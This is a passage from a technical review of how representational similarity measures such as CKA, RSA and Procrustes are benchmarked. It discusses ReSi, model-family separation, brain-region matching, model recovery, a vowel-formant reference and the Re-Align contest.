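ReSi marks correlations that are significant at the 5 per cent level with one star and at the 1 per cent level with two. If the 45 pairs of networks were independent, a correlation would need to reach about 0.29 for one star and 0.38 for two, but they are not independent, because each network appears in nine of them.

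Suppose that nine of ten networks are equally accurate apart from small random differences, and the tenth trained badly. The nine pairs that include the tenth network then have the largest differences in accuracy. Suppose also that a measure gives those nine pairs the lowest similarity scores, but that its scores for the other 36 pairs are random. The expected rank correlation is then 0.48, which would get two stars. But it shows only that the same network stands out in both the accuracies and the measure's scores, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

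On CIFAR-100, CKA, RSA and Jaccard all correlate with accuracy differences at 0.88 or more for ViT-L/32, but all three correlations are slightly negative for the smaller ViT-B/32. A few unusually bad ViT-L/32 training runs could have produced this contrast. A permutation test would guard against this by repeatedly shuffling the names of the ten networks in one of the two tables and recomputing the correlation.

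The stars are also based on different numbers of scores. In some columns, linear regression gets a star for a correlation of 0.21 while Procrustes gets none for 0.24. Regression gives different scores in its two directions, so the test apparently counted 90 scores from the same 45 pairs. The BERT column for output differences on SST2 must include more pairs, because it gives two stars to a correlation of −0.21, and 45 pairs are too few for that.

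With so many measures and networks, some stars will also appear by chance. The accuracy test on ImageNet100 has 164 valid correlations, of which 12 have stars. We would expect about eight if no measure were related to accuracy and all the pairs were independent. Four of the 12 are negative, so networks with more similar accuracy scored as less similar. This part of the benchmark therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one measure to another. The output test is more informative for some networks. On CIFAR-100, Jaccard's correlation with the JSD is positive for all seven architectures and ranges from 0.22 to 0.92.

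### Recommendations and limits

Klabunde and colleagues recommend neighbour measures for graphs, CKA or distance correlation (a relative of CKA that uses distances) for language, and Jaccard for vision. When differences in output matter most, they recommend RSA for graphs, distance correlation for language and Jaccard for vision. They also say that the choice should depend on the task, and that some tasks may need a specialised measure. This last advice has the best support, because a measure's results often vary as much within a domain as between domains.

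Running time may also decide which measure to use. On average, one comparison of ResNet18 representations took about 0.3 seconds with rescaled Procrustes, 2 with Jaccard and 5 with CKA. The slowest measure, IMD from the topology family, took more than 12 minutes. These times come from different machines, so only the large differences are meaningful.

Klabunde and colleagues list several limits. They cannot fully control what a network learns, so even two networks from the same group may work differently inside. They examined only last layers, except in the layer-order test. They did not systematically vary how the data were prepared or how the measures were set, and they did not compare networks that receive different kinds of input, such as pictures and text. That last gap matters because the debate over convergence relies on such comparisons.

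Every network in ReSi is a classifier, and the largest, SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters. ReSi also contains no brain recordings, which are noisy and capture only some neurons. A measure's rank in ReSi is therefore weak evidence of how well it would compare large generative models with each other, or a model with a brain.

### Testing new measures on ReSi

Researchers have begun to use the benchmark for its intended purpose. In May 2026, *From Layers to Networks* ran its random-walk measures on ReSi. They start from a layer's table of similarities *K* and turn it into a table of probabilities for moving from one input to another:

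$$P=\frac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}+\alpha\,CKC$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, *C* subtracts the means, as in CKA, and $\alpha$ is small enough that no entry is negative. Each row then sums to 1. The multi-scale measures compare two networks after one step of the walk and after two. The alternating-diffusion measures multiply the tables of several layers, so that each step of the walk uses a different layer. They then apply CKA or distance correlation to the products, which gives one score for two whole networks.

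Taking two steps of the random walk amounts to squaring the centred similarity table, *CKC*. The rows and columns of *CKC* sum to zero, so multiplying such tables leaves no cross terms, and centring removes the constant part. In the earlier formula for $S_q$, linear CKA has *q* = 2 and its two-step version has *q* = 4, so the extra step makes CKA depend even more on the strongest directions.

The table compares the two alternating-diffusion measures with the best of the 24 existing measures in each setting.

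| Setting | Best of the 24 | With CKA | With distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST2, accuracy | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| SmolLM2, SST2, accuracy | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| BERT, SST2, output (JSD) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SmolLM2, SST2, output (JSD) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| BERT, MNLI, accuracy | 0.32 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| SmolLM2, MNLI, output (JSD) | 0.66 | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet100, accuracy | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
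| VGG11, ImageNet100, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The best score among the 24 measures is a demanding standard, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. But with ten networks, a lead of 0.01 is not meaningful, and neither is the difference between 0.38 for multi-scale CKA and 0.36 for ordinary CKA on ResNet18. The score of 0.74 for SmolLM2 on SST2 is a larger gain, but the same measure scores −0.34 for the same architecture on MNLI.

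The choice of layers makes the gains harder to interpret. For BERT, the paper combines layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 in the accuracy test but only layers 11 and 12 in the output test, and the selection also differs between architectures. If the layers were chosen by their scores on the same networks, some of the improvement is luck. The language models use the same layers for both datasets, so MNLI provides a partial check on the choice that worked for SST2, and the gains do not carry over to MNLI. The existing measures also used only the last layer. It would be fairer to compare the new measures with, say, the average CKA over the same layers.

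One result suggests that the paper ran the test differently from the original benchmark. On the shortcut test for BERT on SST2, none of the 24 original measures scores above 0.64. All six new measures score at least 0.96, but so does ordinary CKA with an RBF kernel, which the paper added as an extra baseline. The multi-scale version of distance correlation scores 1.00, although two thirds of it is ordinary distance correlation, which scores 0.39. Rerunning a few of the original measures alongside the new ones would show whether the improvement comes from the measures or the set-up.

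## Tests against structure known in advance

A test of a similarity measure is more convincing when the researchers know the right answer before computing scores. ReSi's trained groups meet this condition only to the extent that training controls what a network learns. Other researchers have looked for known answers in the families that existing models belong to, in data simulated from a model they chose, and in a physical measurement that involves no model.

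### Separating families of models

*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 vision models trained on ImageNet. The models fall into six families, by architecture and by whether they learned from labelled pictures or from the pictures alone (self-supervised learning).

| Family | Learned from labels | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Yes | 14 |
| Convolutional networks | No | 4 |
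| Vision transformers | Yes | 4 |
| Vision transformers | No | 5 |
| ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows from transformers | Yes | 4 |
| Swin, a transformer that borrows from convolutional networks | Yes | 4 |

They used the same criterion as ReSi's grouping tests, with families as the groups, and expressed how well a measure meets it as *d*′ (d-prime), a quantity from signal detection theory:

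$$d'=\frac{\mu_w-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores within a family, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the same quantities for scores between two families. If scores average 0.8 within a family and 0.5 between families, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases, then *d*′ is 3. Each measure's result is an average over all pairs of families.

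Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, extended the test from four measures to seven:

| Measure | *d*′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Soft matching, which pairs single units, separates the families better than Procrustes, which allows any rotation. Procrustes separates them better than linear predictivity, which allows any linear map. A more flexible map can absorb more of the differences between families. RSA and CKA, which fit no map, give nearly equal results, but the two measures are so closely related that these results are not independent findings.

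The averages overstate how well the measures separate model families. The 2025 paper also pooled all the pairs of models and estimated how often a same-family pair scores higher than a different-family pair. The figure was 93 per cent for RSA, 90 per cent for both soft matching and Procrustes, and 81 per cent for linear predictivity. RSA's figure would be 99.7 per cent if a *d*′ of 3.95 described the pooled pairs and the scores followed normal distributions. A score that is high for one pair of families must therefore be ordinary for another. The advantage of soft matching over Procrustes also nearly disappears in the pooled test.

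Most of the families are small. A family of four models has only six pairs from which to estimate a mean and a variance, and the four ConvNeXts are different sizes of one design. As in ReSi, a measure can also score well by detecting a side effect of the architecture. For example, the units that Wu and colleagues recorded in ResNets cannot have negative activations, while those in transformers can.

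Wu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own test. The families reflect human intuition about which models belong together, but models from different families may converge on similar representations. If ConvNeXt and Swin models do represent pictures alike, a high similarity score between them is correct, yet it lowers the measure's *d*′. Linear predictivity could have a low *d*′ for this reason, since the information that a linear readout can extract may be common to all six families. Wu and colleagues leave open whether its low *d*′ reflects convergence, the demands of the task or a weakness of the measure.

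The ranking partly agrees with that of Bo and colleagues, from the same research group, who tested measures against behaviour. Linear predictivity and the CCA measures did poorly in both tests. But Procrustes agreed best with behaviour, well ahead of RSA, the measure that best separates the families.

### Matching brain regions across people

Brain anatomy provides a grouping that does not depend on how engineers classify models. Wu and colleagues compared ten visual regions using scans of four people who each saw the same 1,000 photographs. A good measure should rate a region in one person as more similar to the same region in another person than to a different region. They compared regions only between people, because scanning blurs together the signals of neighbouring regions in the same brain. They left out SVCCA and PWCCA because having too few photographs for the number of voxels inflated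 those scores. Among the remaining measures, those that preserve geometry or the tuning of single units again did better than those that allow more flexible maps.

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, ran a similar test on variants of RSA. They held out one person and checked whether each of that person's brain regions best matched the same region in other people, and did the same with the layers of artificial networks. Variants that discard much of the detail in the distances, and mainly keep which inputs are close together, still identified regions and layers very well, so a measure can pass this test without using all of the geometry.

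Acosta, Conwell and colleagues, in *Relating Representational Geometry to Cortical Geometry in the Visual Cortex*, tested similarity measures against a finer standard than region names. Nearby parts of the cortex tend to represent similar content, so they compared the representational distances between 11 regions with the physical distances along the folded surface of the brain. They tested 14 variants of RSA, two of CKA and three of the metrics proposed by Williams and colleagues. Those three metrics gave the most consistent results across four people, but a consistent measure can still be inaccurate if it is wrong by the same amount in everyone. Acosta and colleagues call cortical distance a very coarse standard and their results preliminary.

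### Fusing several measures

If each measure detects a different kind of similarity, a combination might separate groups better than any one of them. Wu and colleagues combined their measures with Similarity Network Fusion, a method from genomics:

1. For each measure, build a network that links every pair of models, with stronger links between more similar models.
2. Make a sparse copy of each network that keeps only the links from each model to its five nearest neighbours.
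3. Average the full networks of all the other measures, and pass the result through the sparse copy. Two models now have a strong link if their neighbours have strong links according to the other measures.
4. Repeat this for every measure several times, then average the networks.

The third step replaces the network $P^{(v)}$ of measure *v* with $S^{(v)}\,\bar P\,S^{(v)\top}$, where $S^{(v)}$ is the sparse copy and $\bar P$ is the average of the other networks. This strengthens links that are strong in several networks and weakens those that are strong in only one.

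The fused network had a *d*′ of 12.42 for the model families, about three times the best single measure, and 21.45 for the brain regions. A plain average of the measures did much worse. But these figures probably overstate how much the measures complement each other, because the method makes groups more distinct even without new information. If two within-family scores are 0.8 and 0.9 and two between-family scores are 0.3 and 0.5, *d*′ is 5.7. Setting every score below 0.6 to zero raises it to 24, although the within-family scores were already higher. Keeping only the nearest neighbours has a similar effect. A plain average is not a sufficient control because it doesn't include such a step. A better control would apply the same smoothing to a single measure.

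The fused network also grouped some models across the six families. On ImageNet pictures, self-supervised convolutional networks were closer to self-supervised transformers than to convolutional networks trained with labels. ConvNeXt and Swin models clustered with transformers trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. On CIFAR-10 pictures, the self-supervised models grouped differently. These results may reflect real convergence between families, but a test that assumes the families are distinct cannot confirm it. Wu and colleagues also point out that the fused score does not show which property makes two models similar, so researchers still need the individual measures.

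### Recovering a known model

In a model-recovery study, researchers generate data from one model and check whether their method picks that model from a list of candidates. Because one candidate produced the data, the right answer no longer depends on assumptions about which models ought to be alike.

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used an artificial network instead of a brain as the target. They compared it with six candidate models, including convolutional networks, a transformer and the recurrent network CORnet-S. The target usually had the same architecture as one candidate but a different random seed. They sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, added no noise, and measured similarity with linear CKA and penalised linear regression.

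CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target Han and colleagues tested, although some wrong candidates came close. Regression identified the right architecture for most layers but failed on several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case, ResNet18 looked most like CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain would infer that the brain had recurrent connections too, but ResNet18 has none. Han and colleagues report these results by layer and give no overall recovery rate.

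They then removed the target's own architecture from the list, which is closer to the situation with a real brain. This left 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, and the task was to tell which of these two classes the target belonged to. The table gives the number of target layers on which the two classes did not differ significantly.

| Target | Layers | Undecided with CKA | Undecided with regression |
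|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 24 | 7 | 1 |

CKA was better than regression at identifying the exact architecture but somewhat worse at identifying the general type. It was inconclusive on 15 of the 54 layers, compared with 10 for regression. Scores also varied widely within each class, so a study with only a few candidates could easily favour the wrong class.

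They also found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet with a different seed. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the monkey's visual cortex is about as similar to AlexNet as a second AlexNet is.

### Recovery from noisy judgements

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested recovery with realistic noise. They simulated people's choices in the odd-one-out task, with three photographs at a time, because such choices are easier to simulate than the noise in a brain scan. Each simulation had four steps:

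1. Take a vision model's last-layer responses *X* to 1,854 photographs, and find the matrix *W* for which the similarities $XWW^{\top}X^{\top}$ best predict 4.5 million human choices. The model's odd one out is the picture outside the most similar pair.
2. Add enough randomness for the model's answers to vary as much as people's do. A person agrees with the majority of others only 67.8 per cent of the time.
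3. Simulate answers to new sets of three photographs.
4. Fit a new *W* for each of 20 candidate models to these answers, and test their predictions on photographs that the fit did not use.

Recovery succeeds if the model that generated the answers predicts them best. Avitan and Golan ran 600 simulations for each amount of data, using each of the 20 models as the generator 30 times. Random guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time.

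| Simulated choices used for fitting | Generator recovered |
|---|---|
| Thousands | Below 20% |
| 100,000 | Below 50% |
| 4.2 million | Below 80% |

With 30 candidates instead of 20, recovery levelled off near 70 per cent. Even the general type of model was hard to recover. With 4.2 million choices, the winning candidate had the right kind of training objective in 73.7 per cent of simulations and the right kind of architecture in 70.3 per cent. The architecture result is not far above guessing, because the test had only two classes, convolutional network and transformer.

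These errors were systematic, so more data would not necessarily correct them. A ResNet-50 that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions often had the best fit to data that other models had generated. Its similarities were already close to human ones before any fitting. Models were harder to recover when their similarities had to change a lot to fit human choices, because the fitted version had lost much of what distinguished the original. They were also harder to recover when their fitted representations varied along many directions. Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 dimensions, so differences in the number of fitted weights were not the cause.

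A less flexible fit makes models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people. Without any fitting, a large vision transformer predicted 53.7 per cent of human choices and OpenAI's ResNet-50 predicted 47.8 per cent. With a full matrix *W*, the figures rose to 59.3 and 59.6 per cent, so the transformer's six-point lead disappeared. The flexible fit therefore suits a researcher who only wants accurate predictions, but it is less useful for learning which model works like a person.

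These rates apply to one task and one list of models. Avitan and Golan say their results do not show how severe the problem is for brain recordings, where each picture produces many continuous responses instead of a single choice. They also did not test whether CKA or Procrustes would do better with equally noisy data. No candidate list contains the human brain, so a method that passes a recovery test might still favour the wrong model when all the candidates are wrong.

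### Which inputs tell models apart

Whether a measure identifies the right architecture can depend on the inputs. Han and colleagues repeated their test with four sets of images and scored each set with an identifiability index, $(s-\bar s)/(s+\bar s)$, where *s* is the score of the right architecture and $\bar s$ is the average score of the wrong ones. Images of textures and noise gave the lowest index for every target, even in early layers, although neuroscientists use such images to study early visual areas. Ordinary photographs from the web gave an index as high as that of the ImageNet pictures the networks were trained on, and often higher.

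Part of this difference may come from the number of pictures. The texture set had 135 and the others had at least 3,000. When there are few inputs, standard CKA inflates the wrong scores as well as the right one. If the right score rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the wrong ones rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, the index falls from 0.33 to 0.13.

Researchers can also choose inputs on which the models disagree. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared such "controversial" sets of faces with random sets. In each simulation, one trained copy of a network generated the dissimilarities between faces, and recovery succeeded if another copy of the same network matched them best. The controversial sets gave higher recovery rates in all three families of face images. But inputs chosen to separate models cannot show how similar the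 models are on ordinary inputs.

### Vowels as an outside reference

The studies so far vary the inputs but have no independent standard for how the inputs should be arranged. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, October 2026) takes one from speech. The vocal tract strengthens certain frequencies, called formants, and the two lowest depend mainly on how high and how far back the tongue is. Plotting these two against each other gives every vowel a position on a plane, and phoneticians have mapped these positions since the 1950s. Standard software measures formants directly from a recording, so researchers know the distances between vowels before they examine a model.

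They compared 27 representations with the vowel plane, using recordings in 15 languages with 5 to 28 vowels each. For each representation, they averaged the responses to all instances of a vowel, so each row of the matrix stood for one vowel. They then computed an RSA score against the plane. The table gives the median scores across languages.

| What they compared with the vowel plane | Representations | RSA score |
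|---|---|---|
| The plane itself, as a check | – | 1.00 |
| Pretrained speech and audio models | 8 | 0.90 |
| Spectral features, computed without learning | 3 | 0.85 |
| Audio compression networks | 4 | 0.84 |
| The four lowest formants, unprocessed | 1 | 0.76 |
| Untrained speech networks | 9 | 0.50 |
| A vision model given pictures of the sound | 2 | 0.33 |

The controls make the scores easier to interpret. Pretrained models lead spectral features by about 0.05, which is 9.4 per cent of the interval between the scores for an untrained network and a perfect match. The lead is 8.7 per cent of the corresponding interval for CKA and 6.7 per cent for Procrustes.

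The rank correlations below show how much of the three measures' agreement about these representations depends on the untrained and vision models.

| Measures | All 27 | 16, without untrained and vision models |
|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 |

If the scores were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.78 would mean that CKA and Procrustes order about one pair in five differently.

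Khaous and Wisniewski expected the measure that best recovers the vowel plane to depend on which vowels they compared. Their study is mainly about that dependence, not about finding the best measure overall.

### Changing the vowels

Khaous and Wisniewski's English data has 28 vowel categories, enough to choose many different sets. They drew 500 random sets of vowels at each of several sizes and computed, for each set, the gap between HuBERT, a pretrained speech model, and standard spectral features. The last column below estimates how often the spectral features would outperform HuBERT if the gaps were normally distributed.

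| Vowels in the set | Average gap | Standard deviation between sets | Order reversed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 26% |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 1% |

The number of vowels hardly affects the average gap, but in small sets the choice of vowels matters a lot. Two researchers who each picked five vowels at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, while the effect they want to measure is 0.0545. Some random sets are implausible, such as five vowels that sound nearly alike, but excluding them doesn't solve the problem. When Khaous and Wisniewski kept only sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages, the standard deviation for five vowels fell from 0.144 to 0.113, which is still twice the effect.

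The 0.146 figure is for the smallest sets. The median language in the study has 14 vowels, and for sets of about that size, the variation between sets is smaller than the effect. The variation between sets of 20 is low partly because two random sets of 20 drawn from the same 28 vowels have about 14 in common.

Whether the paper's title is right that a better metric will not save you depends on the size of the vowel set and on whether the conclusion is a gap or a ranking. For the 16 trained and spectral representations, the rankings from two random sets of 14 English vowels correlate at 0.84, while the rankings from RSA and Procrustes on the full English set correlate at only 0.64. At that size, changing the measure alters the ranking more than changing the vowels does. With five vowels, the correlation between two sets falls to 0.31, so the choice of vowels matters more. The study uses five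 vowels for Spanish and seven for Mandarin.

### Why invariance cannot settle the choice

None of the arguments about which changes a measure should ignore helps to choose the vowels. Let $X_S$ and $Y_S$ be the rows of two representations for a condition set *S*. If a measure *m* ignores rotation, then for every rotation *Q*

$$m(X_SQ,\,Y_S)=m(X_S,\,Y_S)$$

The same set *S* appears on both sides of the equation. A rotation mixes the columns of a matrix, while choosing conditions selects or averages its rows, so the equation holds separately for every set of vowels. It doesn't limit how much the score changes from one set to another. The same is true of invariance to scaling, shifting or any invertible linear map.

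Suppose one system misplaces only the vowel in "bird", and another misplaces only the vowel in "boot". CKA, RSA and Procrustes would all favour the second system on a set of vowels that includes "bird" but not "boot", and the first on a set that includes "boot" but not "bird", because each measure is computed only from the vowels in the set.

Grouping the inputs raises the same problem. Linguists disagree about how many vowels English has, and Khaous and Wisniewski also tried merging their 28 categories into 12. Merging raised the scores by 0.077 on average, but by 0.123 for the six weakest representations and only 0.028 for the six strongest. As a result, a strong speech model's lead over its untrained counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224.

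Researchers also have to decide which recordings to include. Many discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. In Polish, the only language where the spectral features were ahead, discarding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds reduced that lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

Statistics can express some of this uncertainty. Schütt and colleagues, in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, argue that conclusions should hold for new conditions as well as new people. They resample both to see how much the results vary. Resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times, so they combine it with separate resampling of people and of conditions to cancel the excess. They checked the method on simulated data from known networks and on real recordings from mice and people. The method assumes that the conditions are like a random sample from a larger population,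 which is reasonable for photographs but less so for a hand-compiled list of vowels.

### How far the vowel result applies

The results on choosing and merging vowels come only from English, because no other language in the study had enough categories. They are most relevant to comparisons in which each row averages many inputs, as in much of neuroscience. In many comparisons of artificial networks, each row is a single picture or sentence, so researchers don't have to group the inputs, but they still have to choose which ones to include.

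The vowel plane also covers only one property of speech. A model that gives more weight to vowel length or the speaker's identity would score lower without being a worse model of speech. The measurements had a median reliability of 0.997 between two halves of the data, but if the software consistently mistook one formant for another, both halves would contain the same error.

Khaous and Wisniewski repeated one of their speech checks on pictures, testing the effect of reporting each model at its best layer. In speech, they estimate that this practice accounts for 46 per cent of the models' reported lead over single-layer baselines. For pictures, they compared three trained vision models with four simple baselines on computer-generated images of simple shapes, where the correct arrangement is known exactly. When they used each model's best layer, a baseline challenged the trained model in one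 of the 12 pairings. When they took all the models at the same relative depth, this rose to five, and the raw pixels scored higher than all three trained models.

The vowel experiments did not test the choice of categories on pictures. Recovery work by Han and colleagues, and similar work with controversial faces, suggests that the choice of inputs matters in vision too, but it measured how well researchers can identify a model, not how much the gap between two models changes with the inputs. The figure of 0.146 is therefore an estimate for small sets of English vowels, not for photographs or brain recordings.

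## What a benchmark of the measures would have to establish

Most benchmarks in this field rank models by a similarity score, and few test the score itself. If a measure misses an important difference, so will any ranking based on it. Wu and colleagues give the example of convolutional networks and transformers, which match brain recordings about equally well on the usual measures. Either the architecture makes no difference to the match, or the measures can't detect the difference it makes. Comparing more models won't settle which explanation is right. A benchmark of the measures would first have to show that they detect such a difference in a case where one is known to exist.

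### A contest with the measure fixed

Re-Align, a series of workshops on comparing representations, ran a public contest at ICLR 2026 to learn what makes representations converge or diverge. Blue Teams had to choose the 20 most similar of 141 vision models, and were scored by the average CKA between pairs of models on a hidden set of pictures. Red Teams had to choose the 1,000 photographs on which the models differed most, and were scored by 1 minus the average CKA. A contest needs a single score, but Cheung, Dong and colleagues (2025) had remarked in *Representational Alignment (Re^3-Align Collaborative Hackathon)*, the announcement of an earlier event, that there was little consensus on which measure is best.

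Competitors look for whatever raises or lowers a score, so they end up testing the score as well. The winning Red Team used only pictures of dogs and their wild relatives. Its report, Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, splits each representation into $X=M+W$, where *M* holds the average response to each picture's category and *W* holds the deviations from it. The similarity table that CKA compares is then

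$$C(MM^{\top}+MW^{\top}+WM^{\top}+WW^{\top})C$$

where *C* subtracts the means. If the pictures include dogs, cars and furniture, the first term dominates, and all competent classifiers largely agree on it. If every picture belongs to one category, all rows of *M* are the same, so centring removes *M* and leaves only the differences among the dogs.

Suppose two networks represent the differences between ten categories identically, but represent the differences within each category in unrelated ways. In each network, half of the variance separates the categories, along nine equally strong directions. The other half lies along 100 equally strong directions that the other network lacks. Linear CKA is 0.92 with plenty of pictures from all ten categories, but 0 with pictures from only one category, although neither network has changed. The normalised Procrustes similarity falls from 0.50 to 0,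 so it gives the shared categories less weight than CKA does.

The selected dog pictures lowered the average CKA to 0.446. Using a single broad category explains only part of this drop, because the team also searched 6,250 candidates for the thousand that produced the most disagreement. A random thousand of the candidates would have been a useful control. Some category structure also remained, because the candidates came from 125 classes, most of them breeds, that ImageNet classifiers learn to tell apart.

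The Blue Team won with 20 small, mostly convolutional networks, which scored 0.759, against 0.556 for the baseline entry. The team had expected transformers to agree most. Its report, Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, based this expectation partly on the *d*′ of 3.91 with which CKA separates model families. But a high *d*′ shows only that models resemble their own family more than other families, not which family is the most uniform. The team dropped the transformers after they scored 0.49 and 0.39 on its practice pictures. Another entry, Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, submitted a set of transformers, which scored 0.70 on the hidden pictures.

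That second team also saw the ranking of two sets of models reverse. On practice pictures from ten easily distinguished classes, a mixed set of models scored 0.96 and the transformers scored 0.76. On the hidden pictures, the mixed set scored 0.68, slightly below the transformers.

*Dogs aren’t Cars*, by the winners of both tracks, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual pictures. It suggests that small networks agree because they lack the capacity to represent anything beyond the categories. The first point follows from the formula, but the second needs more evidence. The contest used only one measure, so its results can't show whether the small networks also agree within categories. Scoring the same 20 networks by nearest neighbours, or on dogs alone, would help answer this. Re-Align plans to keep the challenge running and has invited reports on new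 measures, so a later round could include such comparisons.

### Reasons not to look for a best measure

Williams writes in The Transmitter that neuroscientists should report several measures and stop ranking models on a single leaderboard. He compares their work to kidney research in the 1960s, which found that species with a thicker inner kidney produce more concentrated urine. That correlation mattered because it helped confirm how kidneys work. He argues that similarity scores also matter only if they lead to mechanisms, and that a brain is too complex for one number. Ranking the measures themselves on a leaderboard could have the same problem.

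Researchers who follow the advice to report several measures still have to decide which ones. Two of them may be nearly the same measure under different names, as Williams warns about RSA and CKA. When measures disagree, going with the majority doesn't help, because the majority depends on how many similar measures the researcher included. Readers need to know which differences each measure detects, and a benchmark can show them this without deciding which measure is best.

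Another view is that the right measure depends on the question. Almudévar and Ortega interpret measures such as Procrustes and linear regression as estimates of how well an observer could rebuild one representation from another. The observer can use rotations under Procrustes and any linear map under regression. If so, the two measures do not compete, and one ranks above the other in a test only because it suits the question being tested. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* chooses its measure in this way. Representations that differ by a linear map are indistinguishable under its theory, so it uses a measure that ignores such maps.

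This view explains what the measures mean, but not how well they work on real data. Almudévar and Ortega hypothesize a general link between standard measures and permitted tools. A measure can also fail for lack of data, whatever the question, as CCA may have done in the behavioural tests by Bo and colleagues. Asking whether a model is "brain-like" does not specify any set of permitted tools.

Khaous and Wisniewski, in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, think the choice of inputs deserves more attention than the choice of measure. They call most existing tests of measures intrinsic, because the tests compare measures with one another or with changes that have been argued, but not shown, to matter. Such tests can show that two measures disagree, but not which one is wrong. They also can't detect a bad choice of inputs, which researchers make before computing any score. Khaous and Wisniewski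 would rather find more domains like vowels, where an outside reference exists, than a better measure.

A benchmark of measures also needs outside references, so the two aims are compatible. The vowel plane shows how the vowels should be arranged, but nobody knows which speech model comes closest to it. If RSA and CKA rank two models differently, the plane can't be used to tell which ranking is right. Researchers could turn the plane into a benchmark if they distorted it by larger and larger amounts, because they would know the correct order of the distorted copies in advance.

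### The question, the answer and two kinds of error

A benchmark should specify the question each test is meant to answer. Different measures did better on tests based on behaviour than on tests based on model families, so a general score for "quality" would combine answers to different questions. You et al. similarly argue that a rise in one score does not show that networks are converging in every respect, so researchers have to identify which relations the measure preserves.

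A benchmark's right answer must not depend on the measure being tested, and researchers should check that answer. Ding and colleagues, for example, had to revise their assumption that changing the random seed makes no important difference. Simulation gives a firmer answer, as in the recovery tests by Avitan and Golan.

A measure can match a division into groups by accident, as concentricity did on ReSi's label test, but a graded order is harder to match by accident. Wu and colleagues used brain scans to test measures against such an order. They gave each visual region a level from 1 to 5 in the processing hierarchy and checked whether similarity fell as the levels grew further apart. Among the single measures, RSA and CKA followed the hierarchy best.

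A test also has to penalise a measure both for missing harmful changes and for exaggerating harmless ones. If it penalised only one of these errors, a measure could score perfectly by rating every pair as similar or every pair as different. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, CKA tended to miss damage, and PWCCA tended to exaggerate the differences between random seeds. A single correlation combines the two errors, so a benchmark should report them separately.

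### Making the scores comparable

Chance levels matter most when networks differ in width. The layers in the Re-Align contest had between 256 and 3,072 units, and one team practised on sets of 500 pictures. With 500 pictures, the standard linear CKA between two layers of pure noise is 0.34 if both have 256 units and 0.86 if both have 3,072. Real layers have lower chance levels, but width can still give some models an advantage. Gröger and colleagues point out that neighbour measures have no debiasing formula like CKA's. A benchmark that covers many measures therefore needs a general way to estimate chance levels, such as shuffling the inputs.

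A benchmark must also specify the exact variant of each measure. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes a test in which GULP clustered ImageNet models best, after the researchers had tuned its penalty on large weights. ReSi set this penalty to zero, and GULP scored close to or below chance on five of the six tests for BERT. Because the tests differed as well as the settings, neither result shows how well GULP performs in general. A benchmark must also specify how the data are prepared, as the two Procrustes versions in ReSi showed.

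Each test should be repeated with different inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that similarity scores did not carry over from one image collection to another, but the ranking of model pairs by similarity largely did. The ranking was least consistent for models trained on labels. Khaous and Wisniewski looked for an easier check than repeating the comparison. They predicted that discarding short vowels would distort comparisons most in languages where the discarded vowels were least like those kept. Across 15 languages, the correlation between this difference and the distortion was only 0.12, so their check could not replace repeating the comparison.

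### How far to trust a ranking

As in ReSi, scores for pairs that share a network are not independent. Suppose the score for a pair is $a_i+a_j+e_{ij}$, where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are independent contributions from the two networks and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. The average over all pairs of *M* networks then has variance

$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{M}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)}$$

If the two kinds of variation are equally large and *M* is 10, treating the pairs as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of 2.5. The first term shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of networks, although the number of pairs grows much faster.

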